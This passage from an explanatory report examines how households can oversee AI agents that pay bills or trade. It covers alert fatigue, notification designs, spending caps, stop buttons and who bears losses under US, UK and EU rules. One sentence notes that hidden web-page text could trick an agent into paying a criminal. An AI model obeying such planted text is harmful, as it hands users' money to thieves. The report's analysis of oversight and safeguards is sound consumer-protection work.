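Gentler wording doesn't seem to help. Ben-David and colleagues found that people opened the positive and negative versions of a message equally often, with no consistent difference between income groups. They had expected the positive version to reach low-income users who avoid bad news. The negative version led to more clicks and saved people $11.33 more over four months.

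### How many alerts are false

Software that looks for an agent's mistakes relies on imperfect signs, such as unusual amounts, so it will flag some correct payments too. If most alerts turn out to be false, people start to ignore them all, a problem called alert fatigue.

Let e be the share of payments that are wrong, s the share of wrong payments that the software flags, and f the share of correct payments that it flags by mistake. For each true alert, the number of false ones is

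f(1 − e)/(se)

Suppose the software flags 90% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones, and the agent makes 60 payments a month.

| Payments that are wrong | True alerts per year | False alerts per year | False alerts for each true one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 6.5 | 36 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.65 | 36 | 55.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.065 | 36 | 555.5 |

The alert software is the same in every row, so the alerts become less believable only because the agent makes fewer errors. With one error in 1,000 payments, the household gets three false alerts a month and one true alert about every 18 months.

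Ignoring these alerts can be reasonable. If checking each one takes 50 cents' worth of time, the household uses about $28 worth of time for every error it finds. That is worthwhile to catch an overcharge that would cost $180, but not to catch a single $15 mistake.

A stricter rule would send fewer false alerts but miss more errors. If it flagged 0.5% of correct payments and 60% of wrong ones, the household in the middle row would get about 8 false alerts for each true one. It would also get no alert for 40% of the errors, up from 10%. Better information, such as the contract price, can reduce both false alerts and missed errors.

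The UK trials found little alert fatigue. Between 87% and 91% of surveyed customers thought the frequency was about right, and no more than 5% thought alerts came too often. But a text about an overdrawn account is always true, so this is weak evidence about fatigue from alerts that are usually false.

People who set their own thresholds often choose fewer warnings. In the trial with customers who had no overdraft, the most popular low-balance threshold was £10, although the bank's default was £100. Grubb and colleagues warn that higher thresholds would give people more time but cause more false alarms. They suggest that AI could forecast overdrafts earlier and more precisely. Mint's software was already doing something similar, and it was finding people at risk, since 81% of those in the Mint experiment paid at least one fee within four months. But the experiment didn't compare the software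 with a simple balance threshold.

### What each kind of message would reveal

An agent could message the user about every transaction, only about exceptions, or once a month. It could also announce each payment early enough for the user to cancel it. Researchers don't seem to have compared these designs for financial agents, so the table shows what a user who reads the messages could be expected to catch.

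| Error | Every transaction | Exceptions only | Monthly summary | Advance notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong amount | If they know the right amount | If the software knows the right amount, or the change is large | If they know the right amount | If they know the right amount |
| Wrong payee | If they read the name | If the payee is new | Easy to overlook | If they read the name |
| Duplicate | Likely, if the messages arrive close together | Likely | Likely, if the lines are close together | Only if the agent planned both payments |
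| Omitted payment | No | Only with a list of expected payments | Only with a list, or a good memory | Only with a list, or a good memory |
| Misread instruction | If they remember the request | Rarely | If they remember the request | If they remember the request |
| Unsuitable but permitted choice | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A missed payment is the hardest error to catch because there is no transaction to trigger a text alert. An unpaid item alert wouldn't help either, because the bank sends one only when somebody has tried to take a payment.

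Software can catch a missed payment if it has a list of which payments are due and when. It could then send a message such as "Home insurance, $40, due 3 March, not paid." The list should come from a source other than the agent's own plan, such as the insurer's bills or last year's statements, because an agent that has overlooked a bill may also leave it off the list.

Messages about every transaction have the worst ratio of noise to signal. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the household would read 999 messages about correct payments for each one about a mistake. But these messages arrive while the person still remembers what they asked for. There is some evidence that people respond to a message after a transaction if they can still do something about it. UNSW BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions* reports that customers who got a text after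 such a transaction were 5% more likely to make a repayment the same day.

Summaries suit problems that develop slowly, such as a subscription nobody uses or a budget that gradually stops matching the bank balance. The annual summaries in the UK failed, but that isn't strong evidence against monthly ones, since a customer can do little about an overdraft fee charged many months ago. A monthly summary would at least arrive before a repeating error had run for a year.

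With advance notice, the agent announces a payment and makes it unless the person objects. Unlike with a prompt that requires approval, the bill is still paid on time if nobody answers. But the agent can't tell whether a person who didn't answer agreed to the payment or never saw the message.

The closest tested equivalent is the UK alert that warned customers a scheduled payment was going to fail. It gave them only a few hours, but they only had to move money. When a bill has changed, an account holder may need an evening or a weekend to find the contract, so three days' notice seems sensible.

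The household could combine these designs by getting three days' notice of any new payee or changed amount, an alert when an expected payment hasn't gone out, and a monthly summary of the rest. It would then hear about the $60 broadband bill in time to stop the payment, without getting a message about every correct one.

### Planted errors and scheduled reviews

People may become less alert even with well-designed messages if they never find anything wrong. Airport security agencies deal with this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and telling screeners whether they spotted the weapons. In the search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed far fewer tools when tools were common, which supports this approach. But tools appeared in half of the images when they were common, so the experiment doesn't show that an occasional planted target is enough.

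American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes similar proposals for bank staff who check the work of AI agents. Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggests periodically planting errors in the AI's output, recording whether reviewers catch them, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Coney also recommends rotating reviews between teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes. Reviewers could also rate their confidence, which would identify people who are sure of themselves but often wrong. The suggestions are sensible, but the article gives no evidence of how well they work.

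Planted errors suit employees better than customers. Checking is part of an employee's job, and a manager can explain the tests and correct any confusion. A customer who finds a fake $300 payment might cancel a card or move money before learning that it was a test.

Keeping customers alert might also take a lot of fake errors. If a household makes 720 payments a year and one payment in 1,000 has a real error, it has less than one real error a year. To make errors as common as one in 50, the company would have to plant about 14 fake ones a year. About 95% of the errors would then be fake, and the household might reasonably assume that the next one was fake.

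A clearly labelled exercise would be safer. Once or twice a year, the app could show the customer a copy of last month's payments with two altered, ask them to find the changes, and then give the answers. Programmers who got feedback on their work later caught more silent errors, so the exercise might help. But it wouldn't show how carefully people check when nobody has told them to look for mistakes.

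Planted errors may be more useful for measurement. A company could ask customers for permission to put one fake entry in their transaction list at some point during the year, without changing the balance, and reveal it after a month. With 10,000 volunteers, it could estimate the share who notice to within about one percentage point. Volunteers may be more careful than other customers, but the estimate would still be better than any researchers have now. Each person would see only one fake, so they would have little reason to dismiss real errors as planted.

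Scheduled reviews are easier to adopt. The evidence on attention suggests that payday is a good time for them, since people look at their accounts more when income arrives and may be less afraid of what they will find. The survey results suggest that the review should include questions, such as whether anyone still uses the streaming service, as well as a list of payments. It should also show which expected payments haven't gone out.

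People could end up clicking through these reviews out of habit. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that if you check a system every day and never find anything wrong, "your brain will tune out". That is another reason to review the account thoroughly every few months instead of skimming it every payday.

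## Limits, reversal and who bears the loss

Users can control a financial agent by limiting what it can do, stopping it, and undoing what it has done. Stopping and undoing usually depend on somebody noticing the problem first, but a limit protects users even when they aren't watching. A $200 monthly spending limit, for example, caps what the owner can lose each month through the agent's spending, even if the owner never checks the account.

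### What each safeguard lets through

| Safeguard | What it does | What it lets through | Protects someone who isn't watching? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate funded account | Limits the total loss to the money in the account | Any error the balance can cover | Yes, unless the account refills automatically |
| Cap per payment | Limits the size of one mistake | Small overcharges and duplicates | Yes |
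| Cap per month | Limits the total for the month | Anything that fits under the cap, every month | Yes |
| Approved payees | Blocks payments to anyone else | Wrong amounts and duplicates to approved payees | Yes |
| Delay before payment | Leaves time to cancel | Errors nobody sees in time | No |
| Stop button | Prevents further actions | Whatever the agent has already done | No |
| Reversal | Recovers money afterwards | Errors that nobody notices, or that nobody can undo | No |

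None of these safeguards catches an omitted payment, and any that blocks payments can cause one. They also need updating. A household that has moved may still have its previous landlord on the list of approved payees, so the rent can go to the wrong person without breaking any rule.

At Robinhood, an agent the customer connects can trade only in a dedicated account, with the money the customer puts there, according to lawyers at Husch Blackwell writing on LexBlog. If the customer tops up that account automatically whenever it runs low, the real limit is the balance of the account that supplies the money. The agent can also see the balances, order history and account numbers of all the customer's accounts, even though it can't trade in the others.

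Limits on shopping agents are likely to become common. Besides the spending limits OpenAI plans, users would be able to restrict which merchants an agent could buy from, Axios reported in June. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, Visa also requires companies that offer agentic payments to enforce controls matching what the user delegated. A limit, like an approval setting, is safer if software outside the agent enforces it.

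### A $200 monthly cap

Suppose an agent pays bills that should total $150 a month, and the household caps its monthly spending at $200. A single wrong payment could be as large as $200. If the agent makes a payment that size early in the month, the cap then blocks the real bills.

A recurring error can take less, at most $50 a month, because anything larger would block a bill and somebody would probably hear about it. But an error within that limit can continue as long as nobody looks.

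| Error | Loss after one month | Loss after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong payment of $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Broadband overcharge of $15 a month | $15 | $180 |
| Largest recurring error that blocks no bill, $50 a month | $50 | $600 |

If the cap is K and the correct bills total B a month, the worst single payment costs K, and the worst recurring error costs n(K − B) over n months. The recurring error costs more after K/(K − B) months, which is four months here.

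Lowering the cap to $165 would cut the worst recurring error to $180 a year, but it would also block a legitimate payment if the winter heating bill rose by $20. A separate cap for each payee works better. With a $50 limit on broadband, the first $60 payment fails, and the household has to deal with an unpaid bill instead of an unnoticed overcharge. A cap that resets on the first of the month could let an agent wrongly pay $200 on 31 March and another $200 the next day. A limit on total payments over any 30 days would block the second payment.

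### Delays and stop buttons

A delay helps only if someone checks before it ends. If the agent holds each payment for three days and the household checks once a week at no particular time, a check falls within the delay for about 43% of payments. With monthly checks, that drops to 10%. An alert at the start of the delay should raise these figures, if people read it. Delays suit bills better than trades, since a trade that was sensible when ordered may not be three days later.

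A stop button saves less money when the agent works faster. Suppose a trading agent malfunctions and places a $100 order every ten seconds. If its owner takes five minutes to notice and stop it, it will have placed 30 orders totaling $3,000. A limit of one order a minute would have reduced that to five orders totaling $500. Software could also stop the agent automatically after an unusual number of orders, which would protect an owner who is asleep.

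Stopping an agent can leave a task half done. The agent may have sold one fund without buying the replacement, or moved money out of savings without paying the bills. So a useful stop button would also show what the agent had finished and what it hadn't.

### What an undo button can undo

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that labels each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A transfer from savings to the current account is reversible, because the customer can move the money back. A mistaken purchase of 200 Ford shares is compensatable, meaning that a further action can make up for it without erasing it. The customer can sell the shares, but at the new price and perhaps with tax to pay. A cryptocurrency payment to a stranger is usually irreversible.

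The prototype also lets users list things the agent must not change, and a separate program checks the screen to confirm that the agent hasn't changed them. A household could use this to protect the $1,200 it keeps for rent.

Yang and colleagues had 37 people compare the prototype with a chat interface, using replays in which the agent achieved the same results with both. People felt more able to recover from mistakes with the prototype and trusted it more. The extra trust could be a problem because the agent itself was no better, and people who believe they can undo anything may check less, even though they can only undo errors they notice.

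### US deadlines for reporting a problem

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from personal bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* gives customers 60 days to report an error, counted from when the bank sends the first statement that shows it. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate. It can usually take up to 45 days, or 90 days for debit card purchases in shops, if it credits the disputed amount to the customer in the meantime. A household that reads all its statements every seven weeks therefore has time to report any error it finds.

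Other limits apply to unauthorised transfers, such as those a thief makes. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets them out.

| When the customer reports | What the customer can lose |
| --- | --- |
| Within two business days of learning that a card or login is lost or stolen | Up to $50 |
| Later than that | Up to $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | Also all later unauthorised transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

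Suppose a thief uses a household's account number, without a card or login, to take $200 on the 15th of every month from March. The bank sends the first statement on 31 March, so the 60 days end on 30 May. If the household notices only after 12 payments, it can recover the first three but may lose the other nine, a total of $1,800.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even writing a PIN on the card makes no difference, because liability depends only on how quickly the consumer reports the problem. The law therefore gives people a strong reason to read their statements.

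### When the customer gave the agent access

Regulation E probably doesn't help with the $60 broadband payment. The bank made no mistake, since it sent the amount the agent asked for. The household could get the money back from the bank only if the payment counts as unauthorised.

Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave a card, code or other means of access. If a customer gives a relative their card and the relative spends more than the two agreed, the customer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use it.

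The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. This may not help the customer, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer requires a person. If the agent is only a tool, the customer may count as having made the payment. If the company behind the agent is the person, the customer may have given that company access. The customer's best argument may be that they never handed over a card or login, which is more plausible if they used a wallet that keeps the card details from the agent.

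Goodwin calls the dispute between user and bank "largely settled". It says a user who gives login details to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows unless the bank knew the user had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for banks, treats it as an open question whether giving an agent access triggers the exception, even though banks would benefit from Goodwin's reading. The wording of the rule seems to favour Goodwin where the customer has shared a login, but Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that no regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent falls under the exception.

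The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal makes it with stolen login details. A transfer by a hijacked agent is harder to classify. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into paying a criminal, the criminal never logs in, and the agent uses access the customer gave it.

A credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use is at most $50, and the card networks voluntarily reduce it to nothing. However, a purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which may well include an agent that went beyond its instructions. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and Goodwin says the merchant usually bears that loss. Someone whose agent orders the wrong coat may therefore have a better chance of a refund if the agent paid by credit card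 than from a bank account. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose cheaper payment systems with fewer protections, such as those based on cryptocurrency.

### Banks write the risk into their terms

Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo has treated an agent's instructions as the customer's own. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agreement as saying that the bank does "not monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities". The customer is responsible even when someone manipulates the agent. JPMorgan Chase, Citi and PNC also changed their terms in October and November. Colliander reports that Citi's customers bear the loss even if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked.

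Wells Fargo customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time and keep proof that they did, and they remain responsible until they have told the bank. The bank explains that customers can withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't always see the change. That explanation is reasonable, but the requirement makes the stop button less useful. Someone who disconnects an agent in the agent's own app may think that is enough, while the bank still holds them responsible for anything the agent does.

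These terms can't override Regulation E. Under the CFPB's comments, no agreement may make a customer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan say their terms apply only as far as the law permits. The terms therefore can't settle whether an agent's mistake counts as an unauthorised transfer. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly.

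Customers might have better protection if they use their bank's own agent. Under Regulation E, they aren't liable for mistaken transfers by a bank's employee, and a court might treat the bank's software the same way. Citi's new terms don't apply to its own agents.

### Trading agents and the regulators

Robinhood's terms for agents that customers connect themselves also put the risk on the customer. LexBlog reports that the terms treat an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own, and that the customer "assume[s] all risk" for its trades. The terms also make customers responsible for reviewing the account and monitoring positions, even though Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may move fast and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. The dedicated account protects customers more reliably than their own monitoring does, as long as they deposit only what they can afford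 to lose.

Regulation E offers little help here because it excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities. Disputes about trades fall under securities law, which also has gaps. LexBlog notes, for example, that it is unclear whether an agent that trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice and, if so, which company counts as the adviser.

In June 2026, eight House Democrats put such questions to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), contains 13 questions. They asked whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. They also asked what liability AI developers bear, and whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent. The lawmakers requested answers by 31 July,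 but the SEC doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

FINRA, which regulates US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended. This was advice to brokers on their own use of AI, so it doesn't settle who pays when a customer's agent makes a bad trade.

### The UK and the EU

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive give customers longer to report an unauthorised payment. Customers must do so without undue delay once they know of it, and within 13 months at the latest. The bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day. Customers can lose up to £35, or €50 in the EU, if someone uses their lost or stolen card or login. But they can bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with their security details, whereas US law disregards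 negligence. A bank might argue that giving a login to an unapproved agent was grossly negligent.

Customers have eight weeks to reclaim a payment that a company collected from their account if they hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the payment was more than they could reasonably have expected. In the UK, the Direct Debit Guarantee adds a full and immediate refund when the company or the bank makes an error. A British household whose broadband company collected too much by direct debit would therefore have a good chance of getting its money back. Neither protection would apply if an agent had sent the same amount by bank transfer, so it may be safer to leave regular bills on direct debit and use the agent to check them.

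There is little official guidance on agents so far. In a November 2026 overview, Chargeflow, which sells software for payment disputes, lists a UK Treasury consultation on agentic payments. The company found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents, and notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't include shopping agents among its high-risk systems.

### Should the user or the company pay?

There is a reasonable case for leaving losses with the user, who chose the agent, gave it instructions and benefits from its work. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bearing the loss also gives users a reason to be careful.

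But that reason may not be enough to make people look. The subscribers whom Einav and colleagues studied paid the full cost of forgetting, and still seem to have gone months without thinking about a subscription. UK bank customers paid their own overdraft charges, yet many needed an alert before they moved money to avoid them. This suggests that liability alone won't produce regular checking, although it may still have some effect, since these people might have been even less careful if somebody had refunded them. Liability might work better at getting people to set a cap, which takes one decision rather than continual attention.

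The argument for making companies pay is that they can prevent more errors than customers can. This is convincing for the company that runs the agent, which can study mistakes across thousands of accounts and fix their cause, but less so for a bank that neither built the agent nor saw the customer's instructions.

Users would still have a reason to check for errors if they could get refunds, because a refund normally goes only to someone who notices the error and reports it in time. This weakens the objection that refunds would make users careless. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 law behind Regulation E with giving Americans the confidence to switch to electronic payments, but doesn't measure whether they also became less careful. Users might still set looser limits or choose less reliable agents. Some might also claim refunds for purchases they regret, which Goodwin expects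 but doesn't quantify.

The other objection is that companies would raise their prices. They probably would, since card networks already fund their protections through fees on merchants. Suppose an agent makes 60 payments a month, one in 1,000 is wrong, and each error costs $50. The average loss is $3 a month, so a company that refunded every error might charge about $3 more, plus the cost of handling claims. Users already lose that $3 on average, so most of the price rise would replace losses they now bear. Careful users would pay for some of the careless users' mistakes. If the expense led the company to halve its agent's errors, the extra charge could fall to about $1.50.

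At present, users probably bear most small losses, whatever the law says. Goodwin regards disputes between users and agent companies as unresolved, to be decided case by case on what the user said and what records exist. Few people would pursue such a dispute for $180. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers could bring small claims, partly because many online companies' terms prevent customers from suing as a group.

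A compromise would be to make the agent's company pay whenever the agent breaks a recorded limit. If the household had capped broadband at $50, a $60 payment would be easy to prove wrong. Unsuitable choices within the limits are harder to prove wrong. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books flights meeting all the user's conditions, but leaves one hour between them to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never asked for a longer connection, but most people would consider the need for one obvious.

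The compromise also wouldn't help people who never notice an error, because they never ask for a refund. Regulation E has the same weakness because its error procedures begin only when a customer reports a problem. A rule requiring agent companies to look for their own errors and refund users without waiting for a complaint would protect these people too. Companies would need to record what each user asked for, and someone independent would have to check that they were looking for errors.
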